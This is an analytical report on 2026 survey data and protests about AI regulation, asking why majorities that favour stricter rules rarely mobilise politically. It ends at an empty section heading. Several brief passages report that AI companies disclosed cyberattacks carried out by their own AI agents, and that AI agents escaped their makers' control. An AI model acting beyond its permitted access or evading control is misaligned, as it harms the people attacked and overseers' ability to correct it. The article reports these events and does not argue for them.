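# Public opinion and AI governance: what people want, why most stay passive, and whether they would mobilise

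## The claim of a quiet majority and the steps from opinion to decision

Public opinion on AI governance is what ordinary people think about how governments and companies should control artificial intelligence (AI). Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* describes a collection of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies, dating from 2014 to 2023. Mobilisation means acting politically on an opinion by voting on it, signing a petition, writing to a representative, attending a meeting, protesting or giving money. Many people have views on AI but few mobilise, and people who study the subject or campaign on it disagree about why.

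In the United States, 66% of people want more regulation of AI and 12% want less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 21 October. In February, more than 300 people joined a march in London that PauseAI (2026), a campaign group whose British branch helped to organise it, called the largest protest ever to focus specifically on AI. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reported that dozens of people protested on 17 September in San Francisco, where the two companies develop some of the most advanced systems. On 21 November, hundreds marched to Downing Street in London to ask for tighter rules, according to News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026). Pull The Plug's *Sign Up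 to March Against The Machines* advertises another London march for 5 December 2026, so these turnout figures could soon be out of date.

Answering a poll takes a few seconds, while a march takes most of a day, and many policies with majority support have never drawn large protests. Small protests are therefore compatible with either real concern or very little, so the dispute needs better evidence than the size of protests.

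### The claim and its rival

The quiet majority here are people who hold a majority view on AI but do not express it politically. The strongest form of the claim is that most people already want AI restrained and would act, in numbers that politicians could not ignore, if they had an occasion to. It holds that they have stayed passive because no such occasion has yet arisen. Examples would be a bill to support, a candidate who takes up the issue, a local planning hearing or an accident that makes the danger feel real.

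The claim of a quiet majority has two parts, which come from different people. The first comes from the AI Policy Institute, a US organisation that polls voters on AI. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), its survey of likely voters from June 2026, found that 78% chose mandatory safety standards when the alternative was no regulation, and 8% chose no regulation. The institute makes claims about what voters prefer and how well those preferences hold up when the question changes, but it does not claim that these voters would act on them.

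Some campaigners see their job as moving people from opinion to action. In *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, published by the news outlet Transformer, Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, says that a pause in building human-level AI is already popular with Americans and that his group's job is to channel that popularity into action. Michaël Trazzi, who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices, says in the same article that people need reminding that they have a voice more than they need convincing. In another Transformer article, *The AI safety movement needs normies*, John Sherman, who runs a group called the AI Risk Network, says the task is to persuade people that they can make a difference. That article ends by predicting that Americans' discomfort with AI will probably turn into action, but its possible forms of action include firebombs as well as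 votes, so the prediction could come true even if very few people acted.

Center for AI Policy's *When Polling Is Ahead of Politicians* (2024) points out that US polls found majorities for legalising marijuana, for term limits and for universal health insurance years before politicians began to write such ideas into bills, and argues that AI safety fits the same pattern. The examples are weaker than they look, because Congress has enacted neither term limits for its own members nor universal health insurance, despite long-standing majority support for both.

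The rival claim holds that poll majorities on AI are shallow and will stay passive. On this view, people readily favour regulation when asked but otherwise give it little thought. Some of the support for this claim comes from people who would like the public to be more active. *Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that popular hostility could slow unsafe development, but concedes that Americans who worry about AI when asked hardly ever name it among the country's main problems. Brookings found that many people in the United States and Britain hold mixed or even inconsistent views. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a paper from November 2025, starts from the premise that prominent warnings have not mobilised the public, and reports little strong evidence that they raised public interest in regulation at all.

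The writer Anton Leicht, the best-known opponent of a popular movement for AI safety, accepts that most people seem to support regulation in a vague way and considers that support an asset. According to Transformer, he worries that a badly run movement would use it up on causes such as a moratorium on data centres and lose sight of the gravest risks. One can agree with Leicht about strategy and still think that the public would mobilise. His fear that a movement would escape experts' control even presupposes that enough people would join one.

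Social Change Lab, a British organisation that researches social movements, takes a position between the two camps. In a funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors finance such projects, it says the AI safety movement has failed to turn passive concern into active participation, which it calls a "mobilization gap". It points to an absence of mass demonstrations, little grassroots pressure on policymakers and limited participation in advocacy groups. The gap can be expressed as the difference between the share of people who say they are concerned and the share who act. Both camps can accept that it exists. Social Change Lab believes the right messages could narrow it, but this is a hypothesis, and the organisation was asking for money to test some messages. It concedes in the proposal that virtually no empirical research exists on how to mobilise people around AI governance.

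The strong claim depends heavily on what counts as an "occasion", and 2026 has had several possible ones. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) reports that AI companies disclosed cyberattacks by their own AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Industry leaders called for steps to slow the technology down, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The November march in London came after all this, but its reported size was still in the hundreds, as in February. This is evidence against the simplest version of the claim, in which alarming news is enough. It is weaker evidence against a version in which people need somebody to ask them for a particular thing, because they can read about hacked computers without learning what to do next.

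### Four steps from opinion to decision

The two camps often argue past each other because they have different stages of one process in mind. It helps to separate four.

The first step is attitude, the side a person takes, such as for or against stricter rules. The second is salience, how important the issue is to that person compared with other issues. Salience is distinct from attitude, since a person may firmly favour regulating AI and still choose a candidate entirely on the price of food. In October 2026, Navigator Research found that Americans increasingly wanted the president and Congress to prioritise AI, but ranked inflation and the economy above it. The third step is action, which is mobilisation as defined above. The fourth is response, when somebody with authority decides differently because of what people did or what that person expects them to do.

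An invented electoral district illustrates what happens to a majority between opinion and decision. It has 100,000 adults, 70% of whom want AI regulated more strictly.

| Step | Who is left | Share who pass the step | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | Adults who want stricter regulation | 70% | 70,000 |
| Salience | Those who also rank AI among their most important issues | 10% | 7,000 |
| Action | Those who also do something about it within a year | 20% | 1,400 |
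| Response | Those whose action reaches an official who has power over the decision and is still undecided | 50% | 700 |

Multiplying the four rates gives a final share of 0.7% of the district (0.70 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.007). If everyone who wants regulation also counts as concerned, the mobilisation gap is 70% minus 1.4%, or 68.6 percentage points.

None of these rates is an estimate, but the arithmetic shows where a change would matter. If a campaign raises support in the district from 70% to 80% and the other rates stay the same, the 700 become 800. Even unanimous support would only bring the number to 1,000. If the campaign instead leaves attitudes alone and raises the salience rate from 10% to 30%, the 700 become 2,100. A survey finding of a slightly larger majority for regulation is therefore weak evidence about whether politics will change, and most of the disagreement between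 the two camps is about the second and third rates.

Opponents pass through the same steps. If 12,000 people in the district want less regulation, half of them care a great deal about it (perhaps because their work depends on it), and 30% of that half act, there will be 1,800 active opponents and 1,400 active supporters. Supporters would still outnumber opponents almost six to one in the district as a whole, but a legislator who judged opinion by letters and public meetings would conclude that the district was against regulation.

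People do not always go through these steps in order. They sometimes sign a petition on an issue they rarely think about because a neighbour asks them to, and may then start to follow it. A single event can also raise the rates for salience and action at the same time. Whether 0.7% is a small number depends on the decision-maker. A town councillor would probably remember receiving 700 letters about one building, but a president would not notice that many.

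### Latent opinion and issue publics

The scheme also leaves out the possibility that politicians respond to an opinion before anybody has acted on it. The political scientist V. O. Key allowed for this in his 1961 book *Public Opinion and American Democracy*. He defined public opinion as "those opinions held by private persons which governments find it prudent to heed". According to Andrew Hacker's 1962 review of the book, Key treated latency as one of public opinion's main properties, along with intensity and stability. Latent opinion consists of views that are inactive now but that an event, a leader or a campaign could activate. Wiebe (1957) had already used the term when asking how to estimate the power of public opinion over decisions that voters do not settle at the polls.

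A later political scientist, John Zaller, illustrates the idea with the Vietnam War. In 1963 President Kennedy believed that voters would turn him out of office if he let South Vietnam fall to communism. Polls at the time did not show that voters cared that much. Kennedy acted on his belief anyway, and Zaller thinks it quite possible that Kennedy was right.

Kennedy feared an opinion that the polls had missed, whereas polls on AI find the opinion easily. Any readiness to reward or punish politicians for it remains hidden, and large majorities cannot show that it exists. The claim that this readiness is latent is also hard to disprove, because its supporters can explain every failure to mobilise by saying that the right event has not happened yet. To make the claim testable, they have to specify the event or campaign, the action it should produce and roughly how many people should take part.

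Philip Converse gave the rival claim its best theoretical support in 1964. He used interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 expected if everyone had answered at random. People who had shown an interest of their own in a subject gave much more stable answers. Converse concluded that large parts of the electorate had no meaningful opinion on many disputes, including some that had divided political leaders for years. He also concluded that the public divides into issue publics, minorities who each follow one issue closely and act or vote on it. None of the eight he sketched included a clear majority of the electorate, the smallest was less than 20%, and their members were largely different people.

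By this measure, the AI issue public is the group left after the salience step, rather than the 66% who want more regulation. Politicians would want to know its size. Converse's findings do not show that it must stay small. His interviews date from the 1950s, long before AI was a public question, and an issue public can grow when a subject starts to affect people's work or neighbourhood. Key's and Converse's ideas are easier to combine than the quarrel between the two camps suggests, because latent opinion can become active only if an issue public grows.

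### The decisions at stake

How large an issue public has to be depends on the decision, and "regulating AI" covers several kinds.

The smallest decisions are local permits. Companies that want to build data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs, often need the consent of a town or county. The officials are few and live nearby, and a roomful of residents may be enough to sway them.

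State and national laws require majorities in a legislature, so public opinion has to influence many politicians at once, most of whom represent voters focused on other issues. In the United States, a national law or order can override state laws on the same subject, which is called pre-emption. Voters who have won a state law can therefore lose it through a decision in Washington, where they have much less influence.

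The public has almost no say in voluntary agreements with companies. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that in late September 2026 President Trump and senior figures from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord under which, in Trump's words, the companies would "self-police". Voters did not get to approve or reject it. Pressure on a company has to come from customers, employees and investors, or from the fear that a legislature will step in. The London marchers tried to influence this kind of decision in February when they asked the heads of AI companies to support a pause publicly.

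Treaties are the most remote decision. According to Africanews, the San Francisco marchers wanted a treaty limiting what advanced AI can do, asked the city's mayor to declare a local state of emergency, and urged employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to leave their jobs. The mayor could declare an emergency within days. A treaty needs the consent of several governments, some of which don't answer to voters, and mobilisation in one country can secure at most that country's signature.

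## What surveys find about AI risk and regulation

Attitude is the easiest to measure of the four steps from opinion to decision, and pollsters have measured it often. At least eight US surveys asked about AI between mid-September and the end of October 2026, after AI companies disclosed cyberattacks by their own agents. The surveys consistently find that most Americans want more regulation, but their estimates of how many fear a catastrophe vary widely. Many people in poorer countries are unsure what to expect from AI.

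### How worried Americans are

The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and about a quarter at the right pace. AP-NORC used a probability sample, drawn at random from a list covering the population instead of from volunteers. The margin of sampling error was 2.9 percentage points either way, far too small to put the majority in doubt.

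About eight in ten people in the same poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Boston 25 News, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. These larger majorities are less informative than the 64%, because hardly anybody would argue for AI outside human control, while a person can reasonably think that development is going at the right speed.

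Polls find more support for slowing AI development than for stopping it. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) describes an online Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, in which 55% thought slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. These results only partly support the PauseAI US organiser's claim that a pause in building human-level AI is already popular. A pause goes further than slowing down but not as far as stopping AI altogether, and people who favour a slowdown might or might not accept one.

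The share of Americans who fear an AI catastrophe ranges from a third to almost three-quarters, depending on the question. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll, which ended on 5 October, in which 62% of registered voters thought AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported in mid-September that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. But in an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of a probability sample, conducted between 9 and 13 October, only 33% called the risk of human extinction from AI high, according to The Pulse of NH.

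These answers are compatible. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can agree that AI could risk humanity's future, and be concerned about it, without calling the risk high. The 33% is therefore the better guide to how many people see extinction as a serious prospect, although people surely differ on what odds count as "high".

More people see a high risk of less extreme harms. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack into secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without it. CBS News and Quinnipiac both found more worry about people using AI to hurt others than about AI hurting people on its own. Fear for jobs is especially broad. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, compared with 74% for competition from foreign workers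 and 60% for illegal immigration.

People are also more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than on themselves. In the ABC poll, 57% said AI was bad for society, while 49% said it was bad for them personally and 50% said it was good for them. Some of the worried majority therefore expect AI to harm mainly other people, which may make them less likely to act.

### What Americans want the government to do

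Four pollsters asked about regulation in the weeks before the elections of 3 November. Researchers at the University of Southern California (USC) ran one of the surveys, questioning 2,980 people in October. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026), published on 2 November, reports the results.

| Source (pollster) | Fieldwork in 2026 | Answer | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
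|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNA (Reuters/Ipsos) | 30 September to 5 October | Supports stricter government regulation | majority | 80% | – | 61% |
| Navigator Research | Early October | Wants more regulation | 66% | 74% | 56% | 61% |
| The Pulse of NH (ABC/Post/Ipsos) | 9–13 October | Federal government is not doing enough | about 67% | 80% | 66% | 54% |
| Agsten and Bruine de Bruin (USC) | October | Government is doing too little | 76% | 86% | 72% | 68% |

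Pollsters working independently asked different questions and all found a majority in both parties, so the result does not depend on one particular wording. In the United States, this strongly supports the part of the quiet-majority claim about attitudes. The partisan gap varies more than the overall level. It is 13 points in Navigator's survey, which asked about regulation in general, and 26 points in the ABC poll, which asked people to judge the federal government. Perhaps some Republicans who would like more regulation are reluctant to criticise their own party's administration.

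None of these questions specifies what the regulation should contain. People agree more readily on who should not be in charge of it. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. Navigator Research let people choose up to three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and industry came first with 48%, while 33% chose a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration and 21% chose AI companies. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reported on 2 October that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, more than twice Navigator's figure for a federal agency. However, Navigator's respondents were choosing among several bodies, and many who preferred independent experts would presumably still accept an agency.

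Neither party has won this majority's trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. In the ABC poll, 49% trusted neither. Only about three in ten adults in each poll approved of President Trump's handling of AI, and 54% of voters told Reuters/Ipsos that Congress was not taking the risks seriously enough. Voters who want regulation may therefore see no obvious candidate to support.

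Many Americans also want to stay ahead of China on AI, which could conflict with regulation. CBS News found that most want AI development to slow down but also want the United States to develop AI faster than China does. When Reuters/Ipsos made people choose in September, 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% said it was more important to keep a lead over other countries. AP-NORC found that slightly fewer than half rated competition with China as highly important for the government's approach. Politicians who oppose regulation because of competition with China are therefore appealing to something many voters want, even though most people put safety first when made to choose.

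### Whether opinion has changed

Pew Research Center has the best US series, because it has asked people every year since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Its *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives the results up to June 2026. Each party's column includes independents who lean towards that party.

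| Year | More concerned than excited, all adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 31% |
| 2022 | 38% | 45% | 31% |
| 2023 | 52% | 59% | 46% |
| 2024 | 51% | 55% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 | 52% | 49% | 56% |

Almost all of the rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, around the time ChatGPT made AI familiar to the public. The national figure has barely changed since.

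Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on its yearly survey with Bentley University, reports that 39% of Americans believe AI does more harm than good. That share was up from 31% in 2025 but close to the 40% recorded in 2023, so the trend depends on the starting year. The largest group, 52%, thought AI did equal amounts of harm and good.

Expectations about work have shifted more clearly, towards job losses. Pew found that the share of adults who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Gallup asked about the next ten years, and the share rose from 73% in 2025 to 79%.

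Pew did its last US fieldwork from 22 to 28 June, before the AI incidents of July to September, and Gallup's article gives no fieldwork dates, so neither can show whether the incidents changed people's minds. The October Reuters/Ipsos poll offers the most direct comparison. It found that 62% of voters thought AI could get out of control and risk humanity's future, roughly the same share as in August 2025. Real cases of AI agents escaping their makers' control do not seem to have persuaded many more people that this could end in disaster, perhaps because those inclined to believe it already did. But the two polls were more than a year apart, so the share could have fallen and later recovered.

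In the September poll, 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. Reuters described this as a new high in anxiety, but it is weak evidence of a change, because chance alone could easily produce a difference of almost four points if the August sample was about as large as September's 1,277. Ipsos had also been asking the question only since March, so the new high covers just a few months.

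The best sign of a shift in opinion is the growing support for more regulation, which Navigator Research found rose from 60% in December 2025 to 66% in October 2026. The incidents fall inside that period, but so do months of debate about jobs and data centres, and two surveys aren't enough to tell which of them mattered. Even if the incidents caused the whole rise, they added only a little to an existing majority.

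### Which Americans differ, and on what

Overall concern about AI stayed flat in Pew's surveys from 2023 to 2026, but the parties' positions reversed. Democratic concern rose by ten points and Republican concern fell by ten. Most of the change came from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Concern among moderates in both parties hardly changed.

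The timing suggests that some Democrats may have become more wary of AI because they associate it with Trump. All of the Democrats' increase since 2023 came after the 2024 survey, and Trump, who strongly supports AI and has called warnings about it a "hoax", returned to office in January 2025. His return explains the change among Republicans less well, since their concern had already fallen from 59% to 55% by 2024. Support for Trump's handling of AI does depend heavily on loyalty to him. In the ABC poll, 80% of Republicans who identify with his MAGA movement approved of it, compared with 49% of other Republicans.

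AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, and in the ABC poll 40% of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 24% of Republicans. These gaps make it hard to accept CBS News's conclusion, from a September survey conducted in the same weeks, that views on AI do not closely follow age or partisanship.

Young adults used to be the Americans most at ease with AI, but their views have changed quickly. According to Pew Research Center's *What do young people around the world think about AI?* (2026), the share of 18- to 34-year-olds who were more concerned than excited rose from 40% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, while it stayed level or fell in older groups. In Gallup's surveys, the share of people under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose even more steeply, from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026.

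A plausible reason why people under 30 are more negative about AI than people in their forties is that many are looking for the junior jobs AI could reduce. Fear for jobs in general cannot explain the difference. Mint's *73% of young Americans fear AI will mean fewer jobs* reports that 73% of adults under 30 in Pew's June survey expected fewer jobs, up from 61% in 2024. Those aged 30 to 64 were just as pessimistic, and only those 65 and over were clearly less so, at 63%.

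Women are more anxious about AI than men are. In Navigator's October survey, 45% of women felt more anxious than hopeful about AI and 21% felt more hopeful, while men were evenly split (34% and 35%). Having children does not seem to explain the difference, because mothers gave almost the same answers as women in general, and fathers were more hopeful than men in general.

Attitudes to AI also appear to vary with how financially secure people feel, more than with how much they earn. Navigator found that 49% of people uneasy about their own finances or the US economy were more anxious than hopeful about AI, compared with 29% of those who felt confident. In the ABC poll, by contrast, people at different income levels gave similar answers about inequality, and majorities in every income group saw a high risk to jobs.

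The widest gap is between people who use AI often and people who seldom or never do. In Navigator's survey, 40% of frequent users were more hopeful and 26% more anxious, compared with 11% and 58% of infrequent users and non-users. Using AI may reassure people, but people who already like it are also more likely to use it, and a single survey cannot separate these effects.

Most of these gaps are smaller when people are asked about regulation. Navigator found that 62% of frequent users wanted more regulation, four points below the national figure, as did 57% of people who said they loved AI. In the USC survey, 73% of daily users said the government was doing too little, against 76% of people who never used AI. Age also made little difference, with 74% of Millennials and Generation Z saying so and just under 80% of older people. Young Americans are thus the most pessimistic about AI but no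 keener than others to regulate it. A campaign for regulation therefore does not need to make people dislike AI first, since many potential supporters use it every day and enjoy it.

### Other countries

Worry about AI is less clearly a majority view in the rest of the world. Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026), the largest recent comparison, covers 37 countries. Pew did the fieldwork between 8 February and 13 May 2026, and until late June in the United States, before the summer's incidents. Across the countries, a median of 37% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and a median of 41% were equally concerned and excited. Whether a majority worldwide is worried depends on how one counts the second group, who have concerns but would be an unlikely base for a movement against AI.

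Concern is somewhat higher in rich countries. Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) puts the median at 40% across 18 high-income countries and 31% across 18 middle-income countries. Excitement is rare in both groups, at 14% and 13% respectively. The high-income group includes Britain, Australia and nine members of the European Union.

The difference is larger for work. A median of 55% in high-income countries expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, compared with 36% in middle-income countries. Part of this gap reflects uncertainty more than optimism, because 22% in high-income countries said they were not sure, compared with 34% in middle-income countries. Many people there have heard little about AI. Search Engine Journal's *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* reports that the share of adults who had heard or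 read a lot about it ranged from 56% in Japan to 4% in Bangladesh.

Within countries, people who have heard more about AI are often less worried about it. Among Germans who had heard a lot about AI, 26% were more concerned than excited, compared with 41% of those who had heard little or nothing. More publicity would therefore not necessarily make people in poorer countries as worried as Americans are.

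People can expect AI to do damage and still feel fairly comfortable with it, as in South Korea. Pew found that 76% of South Koreans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, the same share as in Australia and more than the 71% in the United States. Yet only 18% of South Koreans were mainly concerned about AI, while 61% had mixed feelings and 21% were mainly excited. *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (Axios, 2025) reported that concern was also low in Pew's survey the year before, at 16% in South Korea and 19% in India, while Americans and Italians were the most worried at about half. Pew's 37 countries did not include China, so the survey cannot show how favourably the largest public in East Asia views AI.

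Gallup finds more positive views of AI worldwide than Pew does. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed, more adults expressed positive than negative feelings about AI. Of the 37 countries in its own survey, Pew names only Israel as one where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned, although South Korea's figures lean the same way by three points. The two findings may be closer than they look, because Pew offered a middle answer and large numbers chose it. Many of these people might report positive feelings if asked in another way. Gallup also found the familiar divide between regions, and Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, notes high levels of worry in Western countries.

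Over the past year, concern has grown in several of those countries. Pew Research Center recorded increases of nine percentage points in Sweden, eight in Poland, seven in the Netherlands, six in Hungary and four in Australia, but did not report an overall rise in Britain, France or Germany. Among Swedes under 35, the share who were mainly concerned rose from 24% in 2025 to 45% a year later, slightly above the share among Swedes aged 50 and over. In most countries, young people have not overtaken their elders, and Pew found 15 where people over 50 were still more concerned. The worldwide median was 37%, which can't be safely compared with the 34% in Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* from 2025 because the earlier survey covered only 25 countries.

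International surveys provide more evidence about trust in governments than about demand for stricter AI law, which can't be inferred from concern about AI alone. In Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026), about eight in ten people in Pakistan and Bangladesh trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with about four in ten or fewer in Chile, Colombia and Peru. Since hardly anyone in Bangladesh has heard much about AI, the high figure there probably reflects confidence in the state more than any view of its AI policy.

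Pew Research Center's 2025 survey found that people's trust in their own country to regulate AI effectively was as low as 22% in Greece. Americans were almost evenly split, with 44% trusting their country to do so and 47% distrusting it. Republicans were more trusting (54%) than Democrats (36%), although Democrats are more likely to want regulation. Many Americans who want the government to do more about AI therefore doubt that it would do the job well.

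## How firm the answers are and how high AI ranks

Some people in a poll majority held their view before the poll, and others formed one only when asked. If most Americans who want AI regulated are in the second group, their support could disappear once opponents argue against a particular bill. Even people with a firm view may rank AI far below other issues.

### Guesses, cues and agreement

Converse thought the answers he found were unstable because many people had no opinion and picked an answer more or less at random, giving what political scientists call non-attitudes. Guessing alone cannot produce a lopsided result, however, because guesses split about evenly. In the AI Policy Institute's survey of June 2026, 78% preferred mandatory safety standards and 8% preferred no regulation. Even if everybody in the 8% was guessing, only about another 8% would have guessed the other way, so roughly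 70% chose standards for some reason. The same calculation is less reassuring on a closer question. When 65% wanted government review of new models to be compulsory and 22% wanted it to be voluntary, the share who chose compulsory review for some reason could be as low as 43%.

People may still be getting the reasons for their answers from the question. Zaller argued that most people have many half-formed and often conflicting thoughts about a subject, and answer from whichever come to mind first. A question that mentions bioweapons will bring bioweapons to mind. On this theory the answers are sincere, but a different question would have produced different ones.

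Early polls on AI fit the theory well. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed 2,444 US adults in April 2023 and estimated that 48% expected AI to do more good than harm and 31% more harm than good. A few months earlier, Monmouth University had put those figures at 9% and 41%. Monmouth had described AI as computers that can think for themselves, which may have made people picture something hostile, and it had offered fewer answer options. But wording does not explain every difference. Both pollsters asked an almost identical question about creating a federal agency to regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and support was 55% in Monmouth's poll and 70% in Rethink Priorities'.

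Individuals may have changed their views even though the overall level of concern recorded by Pew Research Center (2026) has been steady since 2023. Democrats and Republicans swapped places without changing the total, and any number of individuals could have done the same. Only repeated interviews with the same people, like Converse's, could show whether they did.

Respondents also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them. Agree-or-disagree questions therefore exaggerate support, and the three highest figures in the AI Policy Institute's survey all come from such questions.

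### The AI Policy Institute's forced choices

The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 10 and 11 June 2026, before the summer's incidents. In its main questions, respondents chose between two of three policies at a time. Under "no regulation", AI users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity. Under mandatory standards, companies would have to build safeguards into their most advanced models against extreme risks, such as AI helping to make bioweapons or escaping human control. A ban would make it illegal to build systems more powerful than today's until research had shown they would be safe.

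Respondents preferred mandatory standards to the ban by 66% to 21%, and also preferred them to no regulation. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. Mandatory standards were therefore the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other in one-to-one comparisons, which is about as close as a poll can get to identifying what a majority wants.

Support for banning more powerful AI fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative was standards rather than no regulation, although the description of the ban hardly changed. At least two-thirds of those who chose the ban over no regulation therefore did not choose it over standards. The institute sees the 63% as more a rejection of unregulated AI than a call for prohibition, which seems right. Opinion on data centres followed a similar pattern. People preferred a local ban to data centres with no AI rules by 57% to 21%, but preferred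 data centres with safeguards to a local ban by 47% to 38%. The option with safeguards also included job protections such as retraining, so some people may have chosen it for those.

The full wording of the AI Policy Institute's three central choices, in its *AI Toplines* (2026), mentions no drawback of standards, such as slower innovation, or of a ban, such as losing ground to China. It mentions the dangers that standards would prevent but no benefit of having no regulation. The institute says that most of its policy questions paired each option with its strongest objection, but the wording of these three choices does not support that claim. The 78% who supported standards were therefore responding to a description that mentioned no drawbacks.

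Several other questions did give both sides' arguments, and support was usually lower.

| Form of question | Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree, no counter-argument | A guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems | 86% | 6% |
| Agree or disagree, no counter-argument | Congress should address the risk of losing control of AI | 84% | 7% |
| Choice of two, no costs given | Mandatory standards, against no regulation | 78% | 8% |
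| Choice of two, arguments for both | Government-led standards, against company-led ones | 62% | 24% |
| Support or oppose, arguments for both | Compulsory safety tests before release | 71% | 13% |
| Support or oppose, arguments for both | A formal review process before release | 65% | 19% |
| Support or oppose, arguments for both | Government testing for national security risks | 59% | 23% |

The questions differ in what they propose as well as in their wording, so the table cannot show exactly how many points an objection reduces support by. It does suggest that a one-sentence objection shrinks the majority without removing it, since supporters outnumber opponents by more than five to two even in the weakest result. Support for a real bill would face a much harder test, because opponents would have months and large advertising budgets to make their case.

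Two details of the questionnaire probably pushed answers toward the institute's position. The question about Congress begins by stating that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI, so people who doubted the risk but did not object to Congress looking into it had no good answer. And if respondents saw the questions in the published order, they chose between standards and no regulation after answering 15 other questions about AI, several of which mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons or nuclear attacks.

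Changing the format of a question can reverse the result. When the institute asked whether the United States should work with other countries on shared safety standards, Republicans were in favour by 49% to 33%. Fox News (2026) surveyed a random sample of registered voters in May and made them choose between coordinating with other countries and acting independently. Six in ten Republicans preferred to act independently. Many Republicans apparently accept cooperation but prefer national freedom of action when they have to choose.

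### What the margin of error leaves out

The institute reports a margin of error of 4.2 points. At the usual 95% confidence level, a simple random sample of *n* people has a margin of at most 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*), which is 3.1 points for 1,007 people. A margin of 4.2 points corresponds to (0.98/0.042)², or about 545 people, so the survey is only as precise as a simple random sample of that size. Weighting causes the loss of precision, because adjusting the sample to resemble the population makes some respondents count for several others.

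Pollsters express this loss as a design effect, which is the actual sample size divided by the effective one. Here it is about 1.85, which is fairly normal. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) reports 1.68 for its AI survey of 1,330 adults from a probability-based panel, carried out in February and March. Gallup's monthly telephone survey, which draws numbers at random, had a design effect of 2 in July 2026, with 1,200 adults and a margin of error of 4 points.

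None of this could overturn a lead of 78% to 8%, but it does undermine the institute's claim that partisan differences are negligible. 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans favoured mandatory standards. If the design effect is the same within each party, the margin of error on that five-point gap is about eight points, so the true gap could be zero or more than ten points. The autumn surveys, which asked about regulation in general or about the government's record, found partisan gaps of 13 to 26 points.

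A margin of error covers only chance, but the main worry with this kind of survey is who chooses to take it. The institute recruited people through Cint Exchange, a marketplace for online panels whose members volunteer to take surveys. Weighting can correct the balance of age, sex, race, education and past vote, but not other differences between people who volunteer for surveys and people who never would. The institute kept respondents who failed its attention checks but gave them less weight.

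The institute paid the polling company YouGov in 2023 to repeat some of its questions with identical wording, and the results were close, which counts in the institute's favour. But YouGov also relies on volunteers, and a poll that repeats the same wording can't show whether that wording skewed the answers.

Pew surveyed a probability sample later in the same month, which provides an independent check. The overall figures are close, with 56% of the institute's voters more concerned than excited, against 52% of Pew's adults. Among people aged 18 to 34, the institute found 41% and Pew found 55%. Pew interviewed all adults instead of likely voters and offered different answer options, but a 14-point gap is large even for groups of a few hundred people. The institute's national totals therefore look more trustworthy than its figures for young people.

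### A second sponsor's survey

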